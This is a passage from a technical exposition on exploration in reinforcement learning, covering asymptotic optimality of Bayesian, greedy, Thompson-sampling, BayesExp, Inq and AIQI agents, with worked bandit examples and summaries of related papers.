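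Dividing by $w(\mu)$ also shows how a bad prior weakens the guarantee. Suppose $\tilde\pi$ comes within 0.001 of the optimum in every environment. By the theorem, the Bayes-optimal agent then comes within $0.001/w(\mu)$. If the true environment has a prior weight of 0.01, this bound is 0.1. If the weight is 0.001, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. So in a class that satisfies Hutter's condition, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent from performing near the optimum for a very long time, but not forever.

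### Which classes qualify

Hutter's main example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. This excludes traps, because an agent that can't leave a state can't visit the others again.

To show that a self-optimising policy exists for this class, Hutter describes a crude one. It acts at random for $m^{2/3}$ steps, estimates how actions lead from state to state, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. In a lifetime of a million steps, the random phase takes 10,000 steps and loses at most 1% of the reward. The error in the estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of random steps, so it is also around 1%, up to a constant that depends on the environment. That constant may be huge. If reaching some state takes nine correct choices in a row between two actions, random play gets there about once in 512 attempts.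 The Bayes-optimal agent doesn't need this schedule, but its shortfall in average reward also shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-1/3}$ if the class is finite.

For discounted value, Hutter requires $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t \to 1$, which makes the effective horizon grow without limit. Weights of $1/t^2$ satisfy this condition, but geometric discounting doesn't.

The two-armed bandit from the start shows the difference. With $\gamma = 0.9$, another try of B after one failed pull is worth 0.473 whatever the agent's age, less than the 0.5 from A. With $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$, a single step at step 100 carries only about 1% of the remaining weight, so another try of B is then worth 0.514 and the agent goes back to it. After each further failure, the agent waits roughly five times as long before the next try, but it never gives up on B for good, so it will eventually find out if B is the good machine.

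The theorem doesn't cover $\gamma = 0.9$, even though some policies do learn which arm is better, because its condition has to hold along the history that the Bayes-optimal agent itself produces. A policy that takes over after the failed pull loses 0.05 in value if it tests B immediately and B is a dud, and 0.3 if it leaves B alone and B is good. Neither loss shrinks with time, so no policy that starts from these data can come close to the optimum in both environments. An agent that had kept testing B would have better data, but the Bayes-optimal agent didn't collect them.

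The class of all computable environments fails Hutter's condition no matter how patient the agent is. For average reward over a lifetime, the two doors show this. The good door is on the left in one environment and on the right in another, and a policy that goes left with probability $p$ gets an average reward of $p$ in the first and at most $1-p$ in the second, so in at least one of them it gets no more than half of what it could. This example doesn't work for discounted value, because that comparison starts again after the agent has gone through a door. Orseau's theorem covers that case by showing that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, which it would be if the class met the condition. Some exploring agents do become optimal in every computable environment, but along histories in which they did the exploring themselves.

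### Greedy agents and decoys

A Bayes-optimal agent considers what it might learn from an action when deciding whether to take it. A greedy agent fits one model to its data and takes the action with the highest predicted reward on the next step, so it places no value on information.

The standard example of how exploiting alone fails has two arms that give a reward of 1 with unknown probabilities, say 0.8 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The agent pulls each arm once, then always pulls the one with the higher average reward. With probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the better arm gives 0 and the worse arm gives 1. The better arm's average is then 0 and the worse arm's average stays above 0, so the agent never tries the better arm again. Its expected regret therefore grows by at least 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 per step forever.

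In many problems, though, one arm's rewards also tell the agent something about the others. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when this saves the greedy agent. They give it a finite list of possible reward functions, one of which is true. Each function assigns an average reward to every arm, and the agent always picks the function that fits its data best by least squares. Everything depends on whether the list contains a decoy. This is a false reward function $f_{\text{dec}}$ whose best arm $a_{\text{dec}}$ is not really the best, but which predicts that arm's reward correctly:

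$$f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}}) = f^*(a_{\text{dec}}) < \max_a f^*(a).$$

An agent that adopts the decoy pulls $a_{\text{dec}}$, gets the reward it expected, and so gets no evidence against the decoy. Bayes-optimal agents can get stuck for the same reason.

If there is no decoy arm, the greedy agent's regret grows only logarithmically with time, whatever data it starts with. If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one sample of each arm, it has a positive probability of getting stuck on the decoy forever, so its expected regret grows linearly.

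With two arms whose average rewards add up to a known total, there can't be a decoy. If the total is 1 and the agent learns that one arm averages 0.3, it knows that the other averages 0.7. Linear bandits usually do allow decoys, although their structure looks almost as helpful. Suppose an arm is a pair of signs $(a_1, a_2)$ and its average reward is $\theta_1 a_1 + \theta_2 a_2$, with true values $\theta = (0.6, 0.2)$. The best arm is $(1, 1)$, which averages 0.8. Under the false values $(0.2, -0.2)$, the best arm would be $(1, -1)$ with an average of 0.4, which is also that arm's true average. A greedy agent that comes to believe the false values can therefore keep choosing $(1, -1)$ indefinitely and earn half the attainable reward.

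Slivkins and colleagues find that almost all linear bandits have decoys. The same holds when the reward is a polynomial in the arm or when the agent knows only that similar arms give similar rewards. They also prove a version of their result for general decision problems, including reinforcement learning in repeated episodes. In their interpretation, a greedy agent succeeds without a decoy because the problem is so easy that any algorithm would, as long as it stops pulling arms it already knows to be inferior.

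The result gives only a lower bound on the probability that a greedy agent gets stuck. This bound is about $e^{-cK/\Gamma^2}$ for $K$ arms, where $c$ is a constant and $\Gamma$ is the smallest difference between the decoy and any other function on the list, on an arm where they differ. With ten arms and a difference of 0.1, $K/\Gamma^2$ is 1,000, so the bound may be negligible. The actual probability can be higher, and in the two-arm example above it is at least 10%.

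### Exploration supplied by varied circumstances

A doctor who chooses between two treatments for each new patient faces a contextual bandit problem, in which the agent observes some features of the situation, called the context, before it picks an arm. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that enough variety among the patients can replace deliberate exploration.

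Suppose each patient has one trait, which is +1 or −1 equally often, and each treatment's average benefit is the trait times its own unknown number. The greedy doctor gives the treatment with the higher estimated number to the +1 patients and the other treatment to the −1 patients. Both treatments keep producing data, so the doctor's estimates of both improve.

With several traits, the patients who receive each treatment also have to differ from each other in enough ways. If $X$ is the vector of traits, Bastani and colleagues require a constant $\lambda_0 > 0$ such that, for every direction $u$,

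$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[XX^\top\,\mathbf{1}\{X^\top u \ge 0\}\big]\Big) \ge \lambda_0.$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix, which measures how much the traits vary in the direction where they vary least. The greedy rule divides patients along a direction $u$ given by the difference between the two estimates. The condition therefore guarantees that each treatment goes to a varied group, however wrong the current estimates are. With two arms, linear rewards and few patients near the dividing line, greedy regret grows like $\log T$ over $T$ patients, which is the best rate any algorithm can achieve.

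The condition fails if the model includes a constant term, which lets a treatment be better or worse by the same amount for everyone. The doctor may then wrongly conclude that one treatment is worse for all patients and never use it again, in which case the regret can be linear. Such models are common, so this is a serious restriction.

Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts greedy and tracks the same eigenvalue in the data each arm has received. If the eigenvalue grows too slowly for some arm, the algorithm switches to a standard method with planned exploration. Its regret is logarithmic under weaker assumptions that allow constant terms and more than two arms. When there are two arms and the diversity condition holds, it very probably never switches. They also cite an empirical comparison by Bietti and colleagues in which the greedy method beat a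 wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 datasets, so cases where exploiting alone is good enough may be common in practice.

Slivkins and colleagues use their decoys to reach a similar conclusion for a slightly different model, in which each arm has its own features and all arms share one set of unknown coefficients. If each arm's features vary independently and in every direction, there are no decoys, however many arms there are. Even tiny random variations are enough in principle, although the known regret bound, about $\sqrt{T}/\sigma$ for variations of size $\sigma$, gets worse as they shrink. This result depends heavily on the linear model, which lets data on one patient help predict the outcome for every other. If the agent knows only that similar patients respond similarly, almost every problem has a decoy again.

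### Many good arms

A greedy agent that drops the best arm by mistake loses little if it ends up with one nearly as good, which becomes likely when there are many arms. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies bandits with at least $\sqrt{T}$ arms for $T$ pulls. It assumes that the arms' averages come from a prior on the range from 0 to 1 in which the fraction of arms within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum is proportional to $\varepsilon$.

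The argument is based on the running average of a good arm's payoffs. If arms pay 0 or 1, an arm with a true average of 0.9 or more has at least a 20% chance that its running average never drops to 0.8 or below. When that happens for some arm, the agent can't settle on one whose running average is below 0.8, because the good arm's running average is always higher. If true averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each arm has a 10% chance of being this good, and so at least a 2% chance of being this good and keeping its running average above 0.8. The probability that no arm does both is at most 0.85 with 8 arms, 0.13 with 100 and 0.002 with 300.

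Trying every arm loses reward too, so the best version of the greedy agent first picks a random subset of arms and tries only those. For rewards of 0 or 1, a greedy agent with about $\sqrt{T}$ randomly chosen arms has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, which no algorithm can beat when there are this many arms to choose from. For Gaussian rewards, the proven rate is $T^{2/3}$ with about $T^{2/3}$ arms. In simulations, the subsampled greedy agent did better than Thompson sampling and upper confidence bound methods, which pulled mediocre arms too often. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor and Louëdec, 2021) proves near-optimal worst-case bounds for a similar method, including for bandits with infinitely many arms.

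The advantage disappears when there are few arms. In an experiment on letter-recognition data with 8,000 steps and two features, Bayati and colleagues found that the greedy agent's average regret was much higher with 8 arms than with 300. The result also requires the number of arms to grow with $T$, so it does not apply to an agent that faces the same few arms forever.

### Networks trained only for reward

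The greedy agents discussed so far follow a fixed rule, but a neural network trained on many tasks could learn that exploring first leads to more reward. A policy that maximises expected reward over tasks drawn from some distribution is Bayes-optimal with that distribution as its prior. Perfect training would therefore produce the amount of exploration that maximises expected reward on those tasks.

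Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested how well a real network performs by exploiting alone. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small pretrained language model, to predict the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. The tasks were a three-armed bandit and Frozen Lake, where the agent moves through a small grid with holes in it and earns more the faster it reaches the goal. Each task stayed the same for a block of episodes and then changed. The scores below run from 0 for random play to 1 for an agent that already knows the task.

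| Average episodes per block | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

When a task lasts only one episode on average, the agent has little use for what it learns, and the network does about as well as random play. With 30 episodes per block, it beat Thompson sampling, which scored 0.614, on the bandit. The network's scores also fell when it had a shorter record to draw on. On the bandit, its score fell from 0.547 with a record of 64 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) to −0.052 with 32. On Frozen Lake, it fell from 0.670 with 1,024 tokens to 0.120 with 256.

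Another result fits the theory less well. Rentschler and Roberts also trained networks to ignore all reward after the current episode, which removes any reason to gather information for later ones. The score dropped to 0.408 on Frozen Lake but hardly changed on the bandit. They attribute the bandit result to an effect like Thompson sampling, in which the network's choices depend on accidental details of its record, so they look random when there is little evidence and become consistent as evidence grows. If that is right, some of the "emergent" exploration is a useful side effect of imprecise predictions, and a more accurate network might lose it.

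The design also made the problem easier. The training data came from uniformly random actions, so the network never had to explore to discover that exploring increases reward. Random play also filled its record before each test, and the main measure of exploration was the reward it earned. The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's title, namely that a network can learn to gather and use information if something else has already explored to produce its training data.

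### Language models that settle too early

Most language models have had no such training on repeated bandits, so there is less reason to expect good exploration from them. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on bandit problems described in text, such as a room with coloured buttons, and let them make 50 choices. When the models reasoned in writing before each choice, the 2-billion-parameter model tried an average of 40% of the buttons in problems with 10 buttons, and the models with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. After about ten steps, the models mostly stopped trying new buttons and stayed with the best one so far. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%.

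Leaving some buttons untried isn't necessarily a mistake. Bayati and colleagues' analysis suggests sampling on the order of $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$ arms when there are only 50 pulls, so trying nine of 20 buttons (45%) may be enough. Stronger evidence of a mistake is that the models' regret stayed high compared with a standard upper confidence bound algorithm on the same problems.

The smallest model often wasn't even greedy. When one button appeared many times in its record, it chose that button again in 96% of cases, whether or not the button paid well. The largest model did this in only 14% of cases, but it strongly favoured whichever button had paid best so far. Schmied and colleagues judged 87% of the models' written explanations correct, yet after a correct explanation the models still took the greedy action 64% of the time.

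Further training with reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning made them explore more, but they still explored less well than they should have. The Gemma 2 models date from 2024 and were small even then, so these percentages are a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would behave.

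## Which exploring agents are guaranteed to become optimal?

An agent that only exploits can become optimal if its environment keeps supplying the information it needs. Orseau's theorem shows that Bayes-optimal agents are not guaranteed to become optimal in the class of all computable environments. Several agents that add exploration do have this guarantee, though not all for the same sense of "optimal".

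### Three kinds of convergence

Write $\Delta_t = V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ for the gap between the best attainable value and the agent's own, along the history the agent produces. Asymptotic optimality has three main forms:

- Strong: $\Delta_t \to 0$ with probability 1.
- In mean: $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t] \to 0$. Because the gap lies between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to saying that the probability of a gap above any fixed size goes to zero.
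- Weak: $\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k\le t}\Delta_k \to 0$ with probability 1.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the strong and weak forms with a bandit in which one arm gives a reward of 1 on two thirds of pulls and the other on one third. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and consider three agents that pull the worse arm on different schedules:

| When the agent pulls the worse arm | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
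| With probability $1/t$ at each step $t$, independently | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | No | No | Yes |
| For the whole block of steps from $2^n$ to $2^{n+1}-1$, with probability $1/n$ | No | Yes | No |

The agent in the top row pulls the worse arm with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. It never stops pulling that arm, because $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ grows without limit. But its value at step $t$ is an average over what it might do next, and when $t$ is large, a bad pull with probability $1/t$ hardly lowers that average. The agent in the middle row follows the schedule from the earlier low-regret example. Its gap is at least $0.1 \times \frac13 \approx 0.03$ whenever $t$ is a power of two, but these steps become so rare that the average gap goes to zero.

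The agent in the bottom row is less and less likely to be in a bad block, so it is optimal in mean. But bad blocks keep occurring, and when each one ends, it makes up half of the agent's timesteps so far, which brings the average gap back to about $\frac16$ or more.

Strong optimality implies the other two forms, but Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in every computable environment. Leike helps explain why with an example in which a long path to a better reward may open at any time. The agent can find out whether it has opened only by walking the path for a whole effective horizon, and must do this infinitely often because the path might open just after its latest attempt. A deterministic agent's value drops each time it starts an attempt, whereas a randomising agent can make each attempt so improbable that its value barely changes, and still make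 infinitely many attempts.

### Why fading random actions fail

The simplest randomising agent exploits most of the time and takes a random action with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. Cohen and colleagues point out that this agent may never learn about something visible only once every $2^t$ steps.

Suppose a machine gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Pressing a button at a step that is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) earns nothing on that step but raises the reward to 1 per step from then on. At any other step the button does nothing. If the agent's beliefs give it no reason to press, it will press only through a random action. The expected number of random actions at powers of two is $1 + \frac12 + \frac14 + \dots = 2$, of which only about 0.002 come after step 1,000. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that has missed its early chances has a gap of 0.4 at every later power of two. With $\gamma_t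 = 1/t^2$, the next power of two is always well within the agent's horizon, so the gap stays at about 0.25 or more at every step and even weak optimality fails.

Reducing exploration more slowly doesn't solve the problem. An agent that explores at a rate of $1/\log t$ would eventually try this button when it works, but might never do so if the button worked only at steps 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. For any exploration rate that goes to zero, a button can work so rarely that the agent might never try it at the right time.

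Independent random actions are also a poor way to carry out experiments that take several steps. If the agent acts randomly at time $t$ with probability $1/t$, the expected number of times it ever takes two random actions in a row is only 1. The agents with guarantees therefore explore by following whole plans, which they choose using their beliefs.

### Thompson sampling

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies the Thompson sampler introduced earlier. The sampler draws an environment from the posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, where $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks to zero, and then draws again.

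This agent is provably asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments that contains the true one, with no special conditions on the discounting.

In the earlier example, an action starts giving reward at an unknown step or never does. After the action fails at step 100, the Bayes-optimal agent never tries it again. A Thompson sampler with the same history still assigns a probability of 1/103 to a later start, so eventually about one draw in a hundred makes it try the action again. If the agent follows each draw for 44 steps and the action starts giving reward at step 200, the agent typically discovers this within several thousand steps.

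The proof shows that, in the long run, the environments the agent might draw match the true environment in every respect that matters for choosing a policy.

1. The posterior weights converge. Late enough, a finite set of environments holds nearly all the weight. Each of them keeps at least some minimum weight $w_{\min}$, and the true environment is one of them.
2. A Bayesian agent learns to predict what happens under its own policy. The remaining environments must therefore make nearly the same predictions about the Thompson sampler's own future.
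3. That future includes each remaining environment's optimal policy with probability at least $w_{\min}^2$. (The square allows for a horizon that runs past the next draw, in which case the agent has to draw the same environment twice.) If $w_{\min} = 0.1$, a disagreement of 0.3 about one of these policies causes a disagreement of at least 0.003 about the agent's own future. Since the latter goes to zero, so does the former.
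4. The true environment $\mu$ and the drawn environment $\rho$ thus nearly agree about both of their optimal policies, which gives

$$V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu \approx V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho \le V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\rho \approx V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu.$$

The policy the agent follows is therefore almost as good in the true environment as the best one.

Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, because it follows each draw for several steps before drawing again. In the counterexample, staying put gives 0.5 per step, while a path of two unrewarded steps may open at some unknown time and lead to something better. If the path never opens, the agent still tries it infinitely often, since no failure rules out a later opening. With $\gamma = 0.9$, turning back halfway has a value of 0.45, but the agent carries on, which has a value of at most 0.405. It therefore falls short of the optimal value by at least 0.045 infinitely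 often. Leike and colleagues expect that drawing again at every step would fix this under strong assumptions about the discounting. They leave open whether their agent is weakly optimal, although later papers sometimes describe it that way.

### A finite amount to learn

When the expected information gain exceeds a shrinking threshold $\varepsilon_t$, BayesExp seeks only information for a whole effective horizon. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal step and checks again.

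Why doesn't such an agent explore forever? The uncertainty in the prior is its entropy,

$$\mathrm{Ent}(w) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\log\frac{1}{w(\nu)},$$

and by the agent's own reckoning, its expected total information gain can't exceed this. With 1,024 equally likely environments the entropy is 10 bits. The agent therefore expects at most 100 bursts of exploration that each promise 0.1 bits or more. In the true environment the number could be larger than the agent expects, but only by a factor of $1/w(\mu)$, so the proven bound is about 100,000 bursts. This is a poor bound, but a finite one.

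Exploration can then fade without leaving errors that matter, because the information a plan offers equals the agent's expected prediction error for that plan:

$$\text{expected gain of plan } \alpha = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\nu^\alpha \,\|\, \xi^\alpha\big).$$

Here $\nu^\alpha$ and $\xi^\alpha$ are the probabilities that $\nu$ and the mixture give to what happens under the plan. One term of the sum belongs to the true environment, whose weight never goes to zero. Suppose that this weight is 0.1 and no plan offers more than 0.001 bits of information. The mixture's error is then at most 0.01 bits for any plan, including plans the agent has never carried out. By a standard inequality, the agent's value estimates over that horizon are off by at most about 0.06, so the plan with the highest estimated value falls short of the true best by at most about 0.12. This loss shrinks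 as the remaining information does.

The agent does not need to identify the true environment. If an action gives a reward at step 1,000, the agent may never find out whether it started doing so at step 200 or step 900, but the answer does not affect any future reward.

Tor Lattimore proved in his doctoral thesis that BayesExp is weakly optimal in countable classes if the effective horizon grows more slowly than $t$. This condition keeps bursts of exploration from taking up a fixed share of the agent's time. BayesExp is deterministic, so by the theorem on deterministic policies it cannot be strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments.

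For a finite class, there is even a guarantee with numbers. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, give a version of BayesExp for $K$ candidate environments. It explores whenever some candidate's predictions, under a policy that is optimal for one of the candidates or for the mixture, differ from the mixture's by more than a set amount $\varepsilon_1$. Each candidate has a running tally of its squared differences from the mixture, and the agent discards the candidate when the tally gets too high. Every exploration phase adds at least $\varepsilon_1^2$ to some tally, which limits the number of phases. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of steps at which the agent is more than $\varepsilon$ below the optimum is at most of order

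$$\frac{K}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\,\log\frac{K}{\delta},$$

where values run from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$. No algorithm can do better in the worst case by more than one of the logarithmic factors. With ten candidates, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.1$ and a tolerance of a tenth of the value scale, the proof allows up to about 133,000 exploration phases of some 45 steps each. For a class as large as all computable environments, no such rate is known, and Leike and colleagues think that one is probably impossible.

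### Inq

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presented Inq, short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner", the first agent known to be strongly optimal in all computable environments. Inq also looks for informative plans, which the paper calls expeditions, but never commits to finishing one.

At every step, Inq considers the most informative expedition of each length $m$ that starts now, and also those that would have started $k$ steps ago, for every $k < m$. It takes the next action of such an expedition with probability

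$$\rho(m,k) = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta \times \text{expected information gain}\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. With the remaining probability it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The caps add up to 1 over all $m$ and $k$, so the probabilities always make sense. Expeditions already under way stay on the list so that the agent has some chance of completing them.

Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq's gap goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, provided that its effective horizon stays bounded, as it does under geometric discounting. The prior must also have finite entropy, which they ensure by penalising complex environments slightly more than usual, with weights proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$.

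The proof applies the finite-information argument to each length of expedition. Inq completes an $m$-step expedition with probability at least $\rho^m$, and the expected gain from completing it is at least $\rho/\eta$. Each opportunity therefore contributes at least $\rho^{m+1}/\eta$ to the expected total, which the entropy limits:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_t \rho(m,0)^{m+1}\right] \le \frac{m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)}.$$

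This sum can stay finite only if $\rho$ goes to zero, which requires even the most informative expedition to stop being informative. Inq then accurately predicts the results of every plan of that length, so its Bayes-optimal action is nearly optimal in the true environment. It almost always takes that action because the total probability of exploring has also gone to zero.

The proof needs a bounded horizon because it shows that predictions become accurate for each fixed length separately. If the horizon kept growing, the agent might care about ever more distant events before it had learned to predict them. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class.

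Inq may take a very long time to become optimal, because it rarely completes longer expeditions. At the cap, it completes a two-step expedition with probability around 1 in 144, a three-step one with probability around 1 in 47,000, and a ten-step one with probability about $10^{-30}$. An agent that committed to its expeditions would learn much faster, but it would not be strongly optimal, because its value would drop each time it began one. No computable policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, so Inq can run only on smaller classes of environments or as an approximation.

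Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation with $\gamma = 0.99$ in grid worlds where one cell gave a reward on 75% of visits, averaging over 50 simulations. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed about equally well on a 10-by-10 grid, but Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling on a 20-by-20 grid. The programs could plan only six steps ahead. When the Thompson sampler drew a world whose rewarding cell was farther away, it moved at random, so the result is better evidence about the effects of short planning than about the theorems.

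### Information that is worth having

Thompson sampling and the information seekers waste effort in opposite ways. Suppose one of 100 arms always pays 1 and the others pay nothing, and pressing a button gives no reward but shows which arm is good. Pressing the button yields 6.6 bits of information, while testing an arm yields about 0.08. BayesExp presses the button, but the Thompson sampler never does, because pressing it isn't optimal in any environment the agent might draw. It tests about 50 arms instead. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, discusses this weakness, which also affects methods that act on optimistic estimates.

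Another example replaces the button with a wall that displays 20 random digits, one per visit. The digits don't affect any reward, and Thompson sampling ignores the wall, but BayesExp and Inq have an incentive to read the digits because all 20 together yield 66 bits of information.

*Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) proposes a measure of how much exploring remains to be done that takes the reward structure into account. The measure is on the same scale as value, so it can be compared directly with reward, unlike a quantity in bits. Leike shows that it gives a necessary and sufficient criterion for asymptotic optimality. Knowing everything about the environment is sufficient but not necessary, since the agent can be optimal without knowing the digits on the wall, which don't affect its reward.

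### Random actions that never fade

Taking random actions at a fixed rate avoids the problem with the button that works only at time steps that are powers of two, because the agent is equally likely to press it at random on each of those steps. However, the agent never stops making random mistakes. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove that with this kind of exploration an agent can get as close to optimal as its designer likes without modelling its environment.

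For each available action, the agent AIQI uses a Bayesian mixture of predictors to estimate its discounted reward over the next $H$ steps if it takes that action and then behaves as usual. With probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate. Since AIQI learns the actual $H$-step reward only $H$ steps later, it rotates among several predictors so that each always has complete data to learn from.

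The theorem is that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, suitable settings ensure that the gap $\Delta_t$ does not exceed $\varepsilon$ in the limit, with probability 1. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the settings in the proof include a random-action rate of at most 0.001 and predictions 66 steps ahead. Because AIQI takes every action with a fixed minimum probability, its predictions also become accurate for short departures from its usual behaviour. The agent then does almost as well as it could by changing any single action. Kim and Lee show that if this holds throughout the next stretch of steps, a longer plan can't do much better either.

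AIQI is only approximately optimal because it rounds its rewards, cuts off its predictions after $H$ steps, and never stops acting randomly. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires a smaller $\tau$, which makes long experiments much rarer.

The main assumption is a "grain of truth", meaning that the class of predictors must contain the true probabilities of AIQI's own future rewards. These depend on what AIQI will do, which depends on its predictors. Kim and Lee satisfy the assumption with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that can answer questions about programs that themselves consult it. This is harder to justify than assuming that the environment is computable. The guarantee applies only to data from AIQI's own behaviour. If AIQI learns from another policy's history, it may estimate that policy's rewards instead of its own, so it lacks the property in Hutter's self-optimising theorem.

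The same method repairs an earlier result about Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI has a model of the world and a model of its own behaviour, and picks the action with the highest predicted value instead of planning ahead. The original proof that it becomes optimal assumed, in effect, that its predictions would be good enough for actions it doesn't take. Kim and Lee call such assumptions ad hoc. They make the agent take random actions at a fixed rate and prove, without those assumptions, that it becomes approximately optimal, though they still require the grain of truth. Their theorem therefore applies to a modified Self-AIXI, and it remains unproven that the original agent explores enough on its own.

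### Does exploring beat exploiting?

No policy $\pi'$ has a higher value than the best attainable one, so for an asymptotically optimal agent $\pi$,

$$V^{\pi'}_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_\mu(h_{<t}) \;\le\; V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \;\to\; 0.$$

Here $\pi'$ can be the Bayes-optimal policy with the same beliefs as the exploring agent. Switching to that policy from any history the exploring agent reaches late enough would gain almost nothing. This holds with probability 1 for a strongly optimal agent, in expectation for Thompson sampling, on average over time for BayesExp, and up to $\varepsilon$ for AIQI.

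The inequality compares the two policies from the same history, $h_{<t}$. An exploiter that has been in charge since step 1 would have a different history and may be much better off than the explorer. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and pressing a button either raises this to 1 forever or breaks the machine. An exploiter that thinks the button is likely to break the machine never presses it and gets 0.5 per step forever. An explorer that presses it and breaks the machine gets nothing from then on, but its gap is zero because an exploiter would also get nothing from the broken machine.

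Exploring lowers expected reward under the agent's own beliefs, but this loss also shrinks over time. Kim and Lee prove that if a policy's gap eventually stays below $\varepsilon$ in every environment of the class, its value in the Bayesian mixture eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best. A strongly optimal explorer therefore becomes nearly Bayes-optimal on the histories it reaches.

These guarantees don't limit how long an agent takes to become optimal. Asymptotic optimality doesn't depend on what happens in any finite period at the start, so, as Leike and colleagues remark, an asymptotically optimal agent can be arbitrarily lazy.

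### When the guarantee extends to regret

The explorer can be compared with an exploiter that started at the same time only if the environment lets an agent recover from mistakes. Leike and colleagues prove that an agent's regret per step, $R_m/m$, goes to zero if the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, the environment is recoverable, and the discounting meets three conditions. The weights $\gamma_t$ must all be positive and never increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than $t$.

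Regret measures the agent against every policy run from step 1, including the exploiter's. So under these conditions, the exploring agent's expected average reward is eventually at least as high as the exploiter's, up to a difference that shrinks to zero.

In a recoverable environment, the best attainable value at a late step is about the same, in expectation, whatever the agent did before. An explorer that comes close to this value therefore does about as well from then on as any rival does from its own history. To convert this comparison from discounted to undiscounted reward, suppose the rival's discounted advantage is below $\varepsilon$ from step $t_0$ on. Leike and colleagues bound the rival's total undiscounted advantage after $m$ steps by the sum of one unit of reward for each of the first $t_0$ steps, $\varepsilon$ for each step after that, and slightly more than one unit for each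 step of the effective horizon $H_m(\varepsilon)$.

With $t_0 = 10{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a million steps, this comes to about 20,000 units of reward, or 0.02 per step.

The conditions on the weights can conflict with recoverability. Geometric discounting meets all three conditions on the weights, but its fixed horizon makes recoverability very hard to satisfy, and the two rooms ten steps apart fail it. Weights of $1/t^2$ make those rooms recoverable, but then the horizon grows in proportion to $t$. If the agent repeatedly spends a fixed share of its horizon exploring, its regret might never become small relative to the time elapsed.

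Leike and colleagues suggest $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ as a compromise. At step 10,000, the next 466 steps hold 90% of the weight, and at step one million, the next 4,600 or so do. Walking between the two rooms loses about 5% of the attainable value at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step one million, so the environment is recoverable and the theorem applies. It also applies to any environment with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can always get back to the states that matter. Thompson sampling has low regret in all of these environments. Inq's theorem doesn't cover this discounting, because the horizon is unbounded.

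Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the true environment can have high regret, because regret counts all steps equally while the agent discounts later ones. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 for 20 steps and 0.5 forever after, and the other gives nothing for 20 steps and 1 forever after. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the values are 0.94 and 0.12, so the agent correctly takes the first option. It is 20 units ahead after 20 steps, but the lead is gone by step 60, and from then on its regret grows by 0.5 a step.

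## What happens to such agents where mistakes cannot be undone?

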